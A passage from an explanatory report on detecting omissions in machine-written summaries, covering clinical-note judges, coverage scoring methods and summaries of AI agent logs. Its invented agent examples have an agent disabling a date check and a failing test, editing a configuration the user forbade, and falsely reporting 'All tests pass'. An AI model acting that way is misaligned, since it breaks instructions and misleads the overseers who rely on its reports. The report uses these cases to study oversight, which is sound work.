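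The single prompt finds more omissions than the pipeline at about a tenth of the cost, but it returns only a score, so the reviewer must still work out what is missing. The pipeline identifies the missing fact and quotes the transcript. Both methods miss most of the notes with omissions.

The pipeline's costs support the idea that listing the facts is expensive. Extracting the facts accounts for 19% of the cost and grading them for 71%, so checking them against the note adds little. A simple judge that reads the transcript and note once costs about half a cent. The same list can be used for several notes from one consultation, which reduced the pipeline's average cost to $0.14 per note in this test.

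It is also unclear when a list of facts is complete. Human writers listed an average of 24 facts for each consultation they wrote, while the pipeline listed 39. A cruder program listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover them. It flagged 98.7% of clean notes, because real notes don't include that much detail.

Longer sources make the imbalance worse. If a log is ten times as long but its summary is still one paragraph, the number of claims to check stays about the same, but there may be ten times as many possible omissions. Checking a single claim can also require reading the whole log, as with the claim about the email, but the checker at least knows what to look for.

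Extra work is not the full explanation, however. The researchers gave a completeness judge more time, a ready-made list or both, and tested it on 131 notes with omissions that they had not used to develop prompts:

| Judge | Paired score on omissions |
|---|---|
| One overall score, no reasoning | 0.570 |
| One overall score, with a list of facts | 0.634 |
| One overall score, with reasoning | 0.670 |
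| One overall score, with both | 0.699 |
| A separate verdict on each listed fact | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for roughly a third of the improvement from the first row to the last, though that estimate comes from a single run. A simpler version of the pipeline, which returned a separate verdict for each fact, produced the best result. More reasoning also improved the detection of added and altered content, so it did not close the gap between the two kinds of error. The evidence therefore supports the first explanation as well as the second, because a named fact gives the judge something specific to look up.

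Combining the verdicts into an average loses much of this benefit. In a list of 38 facts, one missing fact lowers coverage by only 2.6 percentage points. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with omissions averaged 92.9%, too small a difference to separate them reliably. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging any note with an absent critical fact caught 20.6%.

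Methods that check only for missing facts are poor at finding false claims. The pipeline's average coverage gave a paired score of only 0.661 on added or altered content, because a fabricated sentence doesn't remove any of the listed facts. A complete review therefore needs a separate check of the summary's claims.

The pipeline's success is partly circular, because the researchers built the test in much the same way, by using a model to list the facts in a transcript. The cruder program's result is somewhat reassuring, because it used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, and its average coverage still gave a paired score of 0.801 on the same notes. A physician also reviewed ten cases where the pipeline and the best single-score judge disagreed, and agreed with the pipeline in all ten. The physician did not know which was which, but was one of the study's authors.

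Results on planted omissions also poorly predict how the methods perform on the output of real products. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes written by commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those without a verified error, compared with 85.1% and 44.2% for the single prompt. Some apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the earlier review was strict about what it accepted as an error. When the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. Anyone using such a method would need to test it on their own documents first.

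### What the reader needs

A fact missing from a summary may matter to an engineer but not to an accountant, while a false claim about the number of failed tests is false for both. Someone checking a summary for omissions must therefore first decide which content its purpose requires. Reiter contrasts summaries with translations, which normally have to convey everything in the source. Checking for omissions is a standard part of evaluating translations.

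A summary that is complete for one purpose can't be complete for every purpose. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give a short argument for this about AI agents. They developed a system that stores an agent's history for reuse as an alternative to summarizing it, so they have a reason to emphasize what summaries lose, but the logic doesn't depend on their system. Let *H* be a history and *C(H)* its summary:

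1. If summaries are shorter than histories, there are fewer possible summaries than possible histories. At least two different histories, *H*₁ and *H*₂, must therefore have the same summary, so *C(H*₁*) = C(H*₂*)*.
2. Choose a question that has different answers for *H*₁ and *H*₂.
3. A reader who has only the summary sees the same text in both cases and has no basis for giving different answers.
4. Any answer the reader gives will therefore be wrong for at least one of the histories.

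In the date-program example, suppose *H*₁ is the original log, in which the agent turns off the check that rejects impossible dates, and *H*₂ is a log in which the agent only reads a file at that step. The corrected summary fits both logs equally well, so a reader can't tell from it whether the program still rejects impossible dates.

A summary can leave out most of a log and still be adequate. Suppose a log contains the answers to 100 independent yes-or-no questions. A summary with room for only ten answers can't distinguish all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, but it is enough if the reader will ask only ten questions and the summarizer knows which ones. An omission becomes a problem when the reader asks a question the summarizer did not anticipate.

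A reader cannot detect every omission from the summary alone, because the text would be identical if the missing event had never happened. A checker needs the source to see what was left out, and needs to know what the summary is for to decide whether the omission matters.

Disagreement about purpose can be measured. In the clinical study, two models graded the importance of the same details without written criteria. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two graders using a written rubric had a kappa of 0.66. The rubric probably doesn't account for all of the difference, because the second comparison used a different pair of models and more items.

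People can apply the rubric fairly consistently too. A physician author and an independent clinician each used it to grade a separate set of findings from real notes. Their grades matched the existing ones in 25 of 32 cases and never differed by more than one level. This agreement doesn't show that the rubric captures what every reader of a note would need.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on which facts are treated as important and which as optional. When the pipeline flagged missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of notes with omissions instead of 24.6%. But it also flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because clean notes often leave out supporting facts.

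Differences in purpose can't explain all the missed omissions. In AbsenceBench, every deleted line counted as an omission, and models still struggled. The best of the eight clinical judge designs scored only 0.683 when the missing fact was critical, compared with 0.586 for supporting facts and 0.568 for peripheral ones. It did slightly better on important facts but still missed many omissions that almost any clinician would care about.

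### Facts that appear twice

A clinical note may record a finding under "Examination" and again in the doctor's conclusion. If the first statement disappears, a judge may see the second and conclude that nothing is missing.

This kind of repetition is common. Of the 1,791 facts that the researchers found in the clean notes, 32.0% appeared in more than one place. The repetition also made the test hard to build. Reviewing models rejected 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact, mostly because some version of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

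The table shows how detection varied with what was left of the fact. The first results column covers the best of the eight judge designs, and the second covers the single prompt that lists facts first.

| What remains in the note | Paired score, best of the eight designs | Notes flagged, single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.690 | 53.3% |
| A fragment | 0.607 | 27.9% |
| A full restatement elsewhere | 0.526 | 7.0% |

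Restatement makes detection harder, but the first row shows that detection is difficult even without it. When no trace of the fact remained, the best of the eight designs was still unreliable, and the single prompt missed almost half of the notes.

Whether a restated fact is missing is debatable. If coverage only requires the summary to state a fact somewhere, a note with a surviving restatement does not omit that fact. The study counts these cases as omissions because 90.2% of the surviving restatements were under a different heading, where a clinician who checked only the usual section could miss them. That concern is reasonable, but the problem is closer to an error of organization than to an omission.

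Excluding the 57 restated facts gives a better estimate of how well the methods find information that is wholly or partly missing. The pipeline's detection rate rises from 24.6% to 30.5% and the single prompt's from 36.9% to 44.1%, but both still miss more than half.

### What people notice

Evidence on human readers is mixed, partly because some studies give them the source and others don't. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two-thirds of the drafts with errors on average, and only one of the 20 addressed them all.

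The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and the same range of the planted factual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites this as a sign that people, unlike model judges, don't miss omissions more often than factual errors. But it also reports that the physicians worked without the source transcript, which the model judges had. A false claim is easier to find than an omission mainly because a checker can look it up in the source. The physicians couldn't do that, which may be why they missed both kinds of error about equally often.

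In the published human tests the study collected, detection rates ranged from about 25% to 92%, varying with the difficulty of the task and whether reviewers had the source. The researchers did not test people on the study's own notes, so it is unclear whether reviewers with the transcript would find omissions as easily as false statements.

The scribe audits suggest that a checklist helps people the same way it helps model judges, by turning each possible gap into a specific question.

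"Omission neglect" is psychologists' term for the tendency to overlook missing information when forming a judgment. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how likely each one was. When the researchers left out major causes, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than they should have. They could have thought of a dead battery or an empty fuel tank themselves, but nothing in the diagram prompted them to.

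Those participants were in much the same position as someone reading a summary without its source, who can notice a gap only by knowing what should be there. A physician may notice that a note doesn't mention allergies, because notes usually do. The user of a coding agent has no similar reason to expect a summary to mention a date check that the agent turned off.

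## Checking what the summary leaves out

To find omissions, a checker must decide what the summary should contain before reading it. The procedure has five steps:

1. State what the reader must be able to decide.
2. Without looking at the summary, list the source facts that bear on that decision.
3. Weight each fact by its importance.
4. Read the summary and judge whether it states each fact.
5. Compute coverage, and name any important facts that are missing.

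The corrected summary of the date-program log, which had a precision of 100%, read: "The agent edited the date parser. All 216 tests passed before its last edit. A time-zone setting may have caused the original failures." Suppose an engineer must decide whether to accept the agent's changes. The weights below are 10 for a fact that could reverse the decision, 5 for one that informs it, and 1 for background. A partly stated fact earns half its weight.

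| Source fact | Weight | In the summary | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent turned off the check that rejects impossible dates | 10 | Absent | 0 |
| The agent ran no tests after its last edit | 10 | Partly stated, since the summary mentions only the earlier tests | 5 |
| All 216 tests passed at step 21 | 5 | Stated | 5 |
| The agent edited the date parser | 5 | Stated | 5 |
| A time-zone setting may have caused the original failures | 1 | Stated | 1 |

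Weighted coverage is 16/31, or 52%. It would be 70% with equal weights and 35% with no credit for partly stated facts, so the checker should choose the weights and the partial-credit rule before scoring. The engineer also needs to know which fact is missing, because a summary that left out something harmless could also score 52%.

One person can write the list for a short log in a few minutes. Researchers have tried several ways to obtain the list and weights for longer sources.

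### Several human summaries

The Pyramid method, introduced in 2004, takes both the list and the weights from human summaries of the same source. Annotators divide these summaries into content units, each no longer than a clause, and weight each unit by the number of summaries that contain it. Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, give an example from four summaries of news about the Lockerbie bombing, the 1988 attack on an airliner over Scotland. All four mentioned that two Libyans had been accused, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three mentioned that the indictment came in 1991, so the date has a weight of 3.

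The score divides a summary's total weight by the highest total possible with the same number of units. Suppose the human summaries produce two units of weight 4, four of weight 3 and many of lower weight. The best four-unit summary has both units of weight 4 and any two of weight 3:

highest total = 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14

Six different summaries reach the total of 14, so the method allows more than one ideal summary. A summary with one unit each of weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 totals 10 and scores 10/14, or 0.71.

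The original pyramid score can hide omissions, because a summary with only one unit of weight 4 scores 4/4. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) also defines a modified score, which divides a summary's total weight by the highest total possible for a summary with the average number of units in the human summaries. If that average is six and the highest total is 20, the one-unit summary scores 4/20, or 0.2. The modified score is closer to measuring coverage, and in a 2005 evaluation it distinguished between systems better than the original score and agreed more closely with other human ratings.

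A single human summary is a poor standard for judging other summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau compared rankings based on fewer human summaries with rankings based on nine. When they used one human summary as the standard, 8% of comparisons between clearly different summaries came out in the wrong order. None did when they used four, and they recommend using four or five.

The weights can still change as more people contribute summaries. A summary of news about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three human summaries but 0.52 against nine. It lacked four facts that most of the nine writers had included, such as the collapse of the airline's rescue talks with Cathay Pacific. The list of units also grows. Four 100-word summaries produce 34 to 40 units, and ten produce about 60.

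A fact's pyramid weight is the number of people who mentioned it, which may not match its importance to a decision. If only one of four engineers mentioned that the agent had turned off the date check, that fact would have a weight of 1. Writing four summaries of a long log also takes far more work than checking one summary, so the method suits building a test set better than routine review.

### Planted facts

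Researchers can avoid having to list a source's facts by generating the source themselves. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) had models invent specific facts and then write conversations and news articles that contained them. Each of these SummHay collections, which were also used in the position tests described earlier, has about 100 documents and 62 facts, and every fact appears in at least five documents. When a system summarizes one subtopic, the researchers already know which facts the summary should include.

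A fact scores 100 if the summary states it fully, 50 if partly and 0 if not at all. One summary of students' advice on exam stress correctly described taking five-minute breaks between 25-minute study periods. It mentioned a meditation app but not that a student used it for 15 minutes each morning, and it left out breathing exercises altogether. Its coverage was:

(100 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 50

With the list already written, annotators needed only about four minutes per summary, and their scores for individual facts correlated with each other at 0.77. Among the model judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.75 and GPT-4o's at 0.72. The cheapest judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, reached only about 0.50. Checking 200 summaries cost $325 with human annotators, $15.10 with Gemini and $6.90 with GPT-4o.

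A team could plant known events in sample logs to estimate how often its summarizer or checker misses them. The planted events don't show what a real log contains, though, and this test weights them all equally.

### Lists extracted by a model

For a real source, a model can write the list and propose the weights. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, did this for summaries of what patients tell their doctors. They used GPT-4 for each step:

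1. List the facts in the conversation and, separately, up to ten possible diagnoses.
2. Identify the facts that the summary omits.
3. Grade each fact by its importance to the diagnoses, with a penalty of 1 for omitting a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other.
4. Group facts that support or count against a diagnosis for the same underlying reason. Each fact in a group of *n* gets a uniqueness score of 1/*n*.
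5. Take the larger of the two scores for each omitted fact, and add them up.

In one case, a patient complained of fatigue and dizziness. The summary left out her low hemoglobin (a penalty of 1) and her slightly reduced heart function (0.5). It also left out a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathing problems (0.1 each), bringing the total penalty to 1.8. The trip could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

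The uniqueness score protects facts that look trivial but are the only evidence for something serious. Eating iceberg lettuce rarely matters to a diagnosis, but it gets full weight if nothing else in the conversation points to a *Listeria* infection. Pain and swelling in the same place both suggest inflammation, so each gets a uniqueness score of 1/2. Agent logs can contain similar facts, such as step 18 in the date-program log, which is the only sign that the program now accepts impossible dates.

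Three doctors reviewed 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with the program 80% of the time on whether the summary omitted a fact and 89.3% of the time on how important the fact was. But they saw some of the program's answers before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement.

### Learning from experts' past summaries

Hospitals have large archives of summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common, and these show which facts the clinicians thought worth including. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 hospital admissions to train a small model to predict which sentences of a patient's record a clinician would include in a summary.

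To create the training data, GPT-5-mini compared 2.9 million sentences from the records with the clinicians' summaries. It labeled 5.9% as directly included, 30.5% as indirectly related and the rest as unrelated. For a new admission, the trained model ranks all the sentences in the record, and a model judge checks whether the summary covers the top 100. Those the summary doesn't cover become candidate omissions for a clinician to review.

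Lin and colleagues measured the ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant sentence ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Guessing would score 0.5. On 750 new admissions, OmitEHR scored 0.828 and GPT-5-mini, prompted to do the same job, scored 0.806, but GPT-5-mini had also written the labels. On 300 sentences labeled by clinicians, GPT-5-mini scored 0.857 and OmitEHR scored 0.820, a difference that could be due to chance.

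The stronger evidence comes from a blinded review in which two clinicians examined candidate omissions from 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Half the candidates came from OmitEHR and half from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence. The table shows the share of candidates that the clinicians confirmed as meaningful omissions.

| Candidates reviewed per summary | OmitEHR, at least one clinician | Model pipeline, at least one clinician | OmitEHR, both clinicians | Model pipeline, both clinicians |
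|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 44.0% | 29.3% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 38.4% | 31.2% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 6.8% |

With ten candidates per summary, at least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates and 83 of the pipeline's. OmitEHR had no clear advantage when only the top candidate was considered. The review included no facts that the summaries already covered, so it can't show how readily the clinicians would confirm any candidate they were shown.

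Checking a summary with OmitEHR took 17.7 to 19.5 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on the model judge. Having a model rate every sentence took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long and cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much. Labeling the training data cost another $678. Because the judge always checks 100 sentences, its cost doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the record.

The review measured how many candidates were real omissions, but not how many omissions OmitEHR missed. To measure that, clinicians would have had to read entire records, at about 580 sentences per admission. OmitEHR may well have missed many, since the top 100 sentences included only 52.2% of those labeled directly included or indirectly related. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to find only directly included sentences, the top 100 contained 78.5% of them.

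OmitEHR can also learn to repeat clinicians' omissions, because it treats their past summaries as the standard. To use this approach on agent logs, a team would need an archive of logs with good human summaries.

### Testing one fact at a time

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose a way to test whether a summary states a particular fact without looking for it in the summary. A language model can calculate how probable a given text is as a continuation of another text. If a summary states a fact from the source, changing that fact in the source should make the summary less probable. The method works as follows:

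1. Choose one source fact, such as "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well".
2. Replace it in the source with a plausible alternative, such as "nearly two thirds".
3. Leave the summary unchanged, and calculate its average log-probability per token with the original source and with the altered one.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first. A large drop suggests that the summary states the fact, and a small one suggests an omission.

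Averaging over up to three replacements makes the result more reliable. The test used 80 pairs of summaries of meeting excerpts. One summary in each pair stated the chosen fact, and the other omitted it or made it vaguer, for example by changing "nearly three quarters" to "a large share". Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters separated the two kinds of summary with an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825. In 72 of the 80 pairs, the best model showed a larger drop for the summary that stated the fact.

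The strongest competing method, an entailment model, scored 0.640. But the comparison did not include the obvious alternative for a checker who has already chosen a fact, which is to ask a leading commercial model directly whether the summary contains it.

Much of the signal came from changes in wording. With one replacement per fact, the models scored 0.713 to 0.779, but the scores fell to 0.591 to 0.624 after the researchers subtracted the effect of rewording the fact without changing its meaning. In one case, changing "simple" to "straightforward" reversed the order of the two summaries. The method also failed to distinguish "two years" from "several years" in one pair.

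An automated check found construction faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, though removing those pairs barely changed the results. COVERAGE-TRACE also requires access to token probabilities and automates only the fourth step of the coverage procedure. Someone must still choose which facts to test.

### Looking for missing topics

*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) presents EmbedKDECheck, which doesn't require anyone to choose which facts to check. It represents each word of the source and summary as a list of numbers, as retrieval does with sentences, and treats that list as a point in space. It then estimates how densely the summary's words fill each region of that space. A source word in a sparse region has nothing close to it in the summary, which suggests an omission. The highest score for any source word is the summary's score.

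In the paper's example, the source reads "The patient underwent hepatectomy and showed no postoperative infection", and the summary reads "The patient underwent surgery." The program would give high scores to "hepatectomy" (the removal of part of the liver) and "infection". It runs on an ordinary processor, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records elsewhere.

The researchers tested EmbedKDECheck on 674 artificial French medical reports. Each had one complete summary and one that GPT-4 had written after a program removed about half the report's sentences. EmbedKDECheck flagged 88% of the incomplete summaries, and 93% of its flags were correct. Two methods using GPT-4 as a judge flagged 99%, but only 68% of their flags were correct. Since half the summaries were incomplete, these methods must have wrongly flagged nearly half of the complete ones.

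Removing half the sentences makes omissions unusually easy to detect, because whole topics disappear. Karkehabadi and colleagues tried an English version of the method on their pairs, where the summaries differed by a single detail, and it scored 0.501, about the same as guessing. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that subtle omissions may be difficult for the method. The method could help find a section of a log that a summary ignores, but not a missing number or qualifier. It also doesn't measure importance, so it can give a high score to an unusual word that the reader doesn't need.

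### What a flag means

A reader needs to know how likely a flagged summary is to have an omission, and how likely an unflagged one is to be complete. The answers depend on how common omissions are as well as on the checker. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 summaries lack a needed fact. The single prompt tested earlier on clinical notes caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the others. At those rates:

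- Flawed summaries flagged: 300 × 0.369 = 111
- Sound summaries flagged: 700 × 0.062 = 43
- Share of flagged summaries that are flawed: 111 / (111 + 43) = 72%
- Flawed summaries not flagged: 300 − 111 = 189
- Sound summaries not flagged: 700 − 43 = 657
- Share of unflagged summaries that are flawed: 189 / (189 + 657) = 22%

The pipeline from the same study caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. The table compares the two.

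| | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed summaries flagged, out of 300 | 111 | 74 |
| Sound summaries flagged, out of 700 | 43 | 19 |
| Flagged summaries that are flawed | 72% | 80% |
| Unflagged summaries that are flawed | 22% | 25% |

A flag from either checker is worth investigating, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a summary is complete. A summary with a 30% chance of lacking a needed fact before any check still has a 22% chance after passing the single prompt. To reduce that to 5% with the same false-alarm rate, a checker would have to catch about 88% of the incomplete summaries. EmbedKDECheck caught that many in its own test, but only because the incomplete summaries there were missing so much.

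Flags are less reliable when omissions are rarer. If 5% of summaries lack a needed fact, about 24% of the single prompt's flags and about 32% of the pipeline's are correct. A team can estimate the omission rate and the checker's error rates by reviewing a random sample that includes unflagged summaries.

### How the procedure goes wrong

The most serious mistake is to build the list from the summary. Someone who reads the corrected summary first might list only the edit, the passing tests and the possible cause of the failures. The summary covers all three, so its coverage would be 100% even though it omits the disabled date check.

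Combining summaries from several systems makes the list longer, but the summaries may still all leave out the same fact. Nenkova and colleagues make the related point that when an evaluation draws its units mostly from system output, a fact's appearance in that output is not evidence that it is important. A checker can take extra facts from machine-written summaries but should still go through the source independently and weight each fact by how much it matters to the reader's decision.

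A list of required facts can also be so long that every brief summary fails. The 750 test admissions in *OmitEHR* had an average of about 219 sentences each that were at least indirectly related to the clinician's summary, but only 34 that were directly included. The cruder program in the clinical-note study flagged almost every sound note because its list was too long. A checker can shorten the list by keeping only facts whose absence might change the reader's decision. If the summary has a length limit, the modified Pyramid score is fairer because it compares the summary with the best one possible at a realistic length.

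Changing the weights after seeing the result can produce almost any score. In the date-program example, reducing the weights of the two most important facts from 10 to 1 raises coverage from 52% to 88% for the same summary. Someone might defend the lower weights by arguing that impossible dates are rare or that the last edit was small. Either argument could be right, but they should make it before anyone has read the summary. If a checker later finds a good reason to change a weight, the new weight should apply to every summary in the comparison.

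The last common mistake is to count a fact as present when the summary contains only part of it. For example, a summary that says a contract lasts "several years" leaves out that it lasts six. OmitEHR's judge can make this mistake because it treats indirectly related source sentences as covered, even if they add a value, time or method that the summary doesn't state. These made up 25.1% of the sentences it checked in the clinician review, about as many as it classed as omitted. Some of them may have contained details the reader needed.

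*MED-OMIT* uses the opposite rule, counting a whole fact as omitted if any part of it is missing, such as "severe" from "severe pain". This catches lost qualifiers but can be too strict. In one case, the program counted a fact as omitted because the summary mentioned a patient's attempt to follow a low-sodium diet but not the foods she was avoiding.

Half credit can hide the loss of the one detail that matters, so it is better to include that detail when writing the source fact. If the source fact is only that the agent "changed how the program validates dates", a summary with the same vague wording gets full credit. If the source fact is that the agent "turned off the check that rejects impossible dates", the vague summary fails. It should fail, because the engineer could accept the change after reading it without knowing that the check is off.

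## What to expect from a summary of an agent log

The findings so far come mostly from novels, news, consultations and other material that people produced for each other. Summaries of agent logs will probably contain the same kinds of error, but at different rates. Some features of logs make omissions more likely, and others make them easier to detect.

### How a log differs from a document

Most steps in a log are routine. *IdeaTrail* (2026) describes logs from agents that develop research ideas, in which 87.7% of tool calls read or retrieved something and only 9.5% wrote or edited a file. Commands that can do lasting damage are much rarer. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Only 0.3% of the 355,942 tool calls, or about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern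 for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents.

Even a short run can produce a long log. The 3,973 logs in *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), from agents fixing reported software bugs, average 35,664 lines. Graphs of what the agent did in each log average about 35 nodes, or one for every thousand lines.

Much of a log is program output, and a program may print a serious warning in the same format as a trivial one. A journalist, by contrast, puts the main point first, and a judge labels the ruling. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, calls logs "noisy, temporally dense, uneven in informativeness". It finds that the most effective systems first select and organize what the model will see, rather than summarizing raw logs directly.

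Small details also matter more, because later steps use them. A file path that one tool returns may be the input to the next. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression*, point out that removing one such detail can leave a history that still makes sense but is no longer enough to continue the work. A paraphrase that would be harmless in a news summary can also be an error in a log summary. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, therefore keep every command word for word when they summarize the logs of security-testing agents. One failure they describe comes from putting double quotes around a command, which makes the system fill in a variable too early.

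Logs also record work that the agent later undid. If the agent makes an edit at step 15 and reverses it at step 20, the log shows both steps, even though the final code doesn't include the edit. Zhuang and colleagues treat each retry and each new version of a file as a separate event to keep their program from treating an old version as the current one.

Agents write down their plans between actions, and models can misjudge whether such text states an intention. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked a model to list only the actions that an agent said it intended to take. In a sample of 50 passages, 33 of the 171 intentions it listed were not in the text. The model inferred some from a description of a fix and took others from a plan that the agent was describing rather than proposing.

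### A 60-step example

In this invented run, a user asks an agent to fix a parser that reads invoices and tells it not to change the deployment configuration. The log has 60 steps, including these:

- Steps 15–26: The agent tries two fixes. Both fail, and it undoes them.
- Step 27: It upgrades a library that the parser depends on.
- Step 31: It edits the deployment configuration.
- Steps 33–44: It edits three parser files.
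- Step 46: It disables a test that still fails.
- Step 50: It runs the parser on the invoice that caused the original error, and the parser now reads it correctly.
- Step 53: It runs one of the project's 14 test files, and every test in it passes.
- Step 57: It deletes its temporary files.

The summary reads: "I fixed the parser, changed three parser files and deleted the temporary files. All tests pass." The log supports the first three claims but not the last, so the summary's precision is 75%.

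An engineer deciding whether to accept the work needs eight facts. A weight of 3 means the fact could reverse the decision.

| Source fact | Weight | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited a configuration that the user had told it not to change | 3 | 0 |
| It disabled a failing test | 3 | 0 |
| It ran only one of 14 test files | 3 | 0 |
| It fixed the parser | 2 | 2 |
| It upgraded a dependency | 2 | 0 |
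| It changed three parser files | 1 | 1 |
| It deleted its temporary files | 1 | 1 |
| Its earlier attempts failed | 1 | 0 |

Coverage is 4/16, or 25%.

Deleting "All tests pass" raises precision to 3/3, but coverage stays at 4/16. The engineer no longer has a false assurance, but still doesn't know about the configuration edit, the disabled test or the 13 test files that the agent never ran. Rewording the claim to "The tests in one of the 14 test files pass" is better, because it also gives a precision of 100% but raises coverage to 7/16, or 44%. A system that rewards only precision doesn't favor the rewording over deletion, which is simpler.

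Checking the false claim would lead a reviewer to step 53, and so to one of the three most important omissions. It would not lead them to the configuration edit, and it might not lead them to the disabled test.

### Which document findings should carry over

The table gives seven predictions for summaries of agent logs, with the document findings behind them.

| Prediction | Finding in documents | How far it should carry over |
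|---|---|---|
| Summaries drop one-off events among routine steps | Models omitted much more than they invented, especially from long meetings | Far for omissions in general, less certainly for one-off events |
| Summaries report middle steps less faithfully | Support was often lower for the middle of the input, usually by a few points | Not far |
| Closing claims about outcomes are the least reliable | Support often fell toward the end of a summary | Partly, and more because of content than position |
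| Partial or tentative results become complete or settled | Summaries of papers broadened conclusions, and medical notes recorded plans as done | Far |
| Summaries confuse failed attempts with the final state | Summaries of novels often misstated a character's situation or the order of events | Partly |
| Repeated summarizing compounds the loss | After the first pass, the model sees only its own summary of earlier material | Far |
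| A model judge passes an incomplete summary | Judges did little better than guessing when a clinical note lacked a fact | Far |

The prediction about one-off events is partly an inference. The study of legal opinions suggested that scattered facts are harder to cover, but its evidence was weak. An unusual command might stand out among hundreds of file reads. But important points often recur in a novel or a meeting, whereas a log may record a forbidden edit only once. Spot checks are a poor safeguard, because a reviewer who opens 10 of the 60 steps at random has a one-in-six chance of seeing the configuration edit.

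Position in the log is a weaker guide to where a summary will have errors, because it is hard to separate from content. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) examined ten runs in which an agent investigated a system failure. The agent spent about 30% of its tool calls getting oriented and planning before it collected most of its evidence. If coding runs follow a similar pattern, the middle contains most of the edits and failed attempts. A summary may misreport those steps because they are complicated, not because they are in the middle.

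The late decline in support may matter less for self-reports because they are short. Those that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained just under four claims on average. But about a third of those claims were about outcomes, which are risky wherever they appear. Whether "All tests pass" is true depends on which tests the agent ran, whether it disabled any and whether it edited the code afterward, while a claim such as "I deleted the temporary files" usually depends on one step. Unlike most document summaries, a self-report also describes its author's own work. Document studies can't show whether that makes an agent's claims about success less reliable.

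Logs give a summarizer more chances than most documents do to misstate whether something was planned, partly done or finished. A log may contain "I'll run the full test suite" a few lines before a command that runs one file. If the summarizer relies on the sentence, it will report a plan as an action. Even if it relies on the command, it can still report a partial result as a complete one, as in the example.

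Confusion between attempts and final states should be at least as common in summaries of agent logs as in summaries of novels, because an agent may change the same file many times. But it should be easier to catch, because an engineer can compare the project's files before and after the run, while a reader of a novel has only the text. That comparison shows what the final code contains, but not which fixes the agent tried and abandoned.

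Losses compound because of how repeated summarizing works, so they should compound for any long source. In *AgentEHR*, Liao, Xuan and colleagues (2026) describe an additional risk for agents that search patient records, which is that a summary may drop a detail that looks irrelevant early on but becomes crucial after a later result. In their tests, replacing the history with running summaries lowered the strongest model's score but raised the scores of some weaker models, probably because a shorter history also has advantages.

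If a summary omits the contents of a file, the agent can usually open the file again. But it can't recover the user's instruction to leave the configuration alone, or its own reason for abandoning a fix, unless it can still read the original log. The omissions that matter most are therefore likely to involve instructions and past decisions.

The prediction about model judges has the strongest evidence. In the test with deleted lines, the best models had the most trouble with code changes, which resemble an agent log more than poems or clinical notes do. Newer models may do better.

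Judges may also be poor at finding false claims in self-reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reviewed a model's verdicts on 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human review found unsupported. The gap between how well judges find false content and how well they find missing content could therefore be smaller for logs than for clinical notes, because judges do worse on the false content.

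### Errors in summaries of software material

*SLS-Bench* provides the closest evidence on summaries of machine-written logs. Each of its 90 tasks gives an agent an artificial log of a system failure, based on a real incident report. The logs average 56,000 entries. The agent searches the log with Python and writes a report on the system, the course of the incident and its cause. Two model judges then compare the report with a reference, and their scores are averaged on a scale from 0 to 1.

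GPT-5.4, the best of the 14 models, scored 0.73, just below the 0.75 that represents a good match. Claude Opus 4.6 scored up to 0.61. The best models came close to full marks for diagnosing the failure, but usually scored between 0.7 and 0.8 for tracing how it unfolded and for supporting their conclusions with evidence. The main problem in GPT-5.4's least well-supported reports was omitted or misinterpreted critical evidence. Iakovlev and colleagues do not report how often each error occurred, so it is unclear which is more common.

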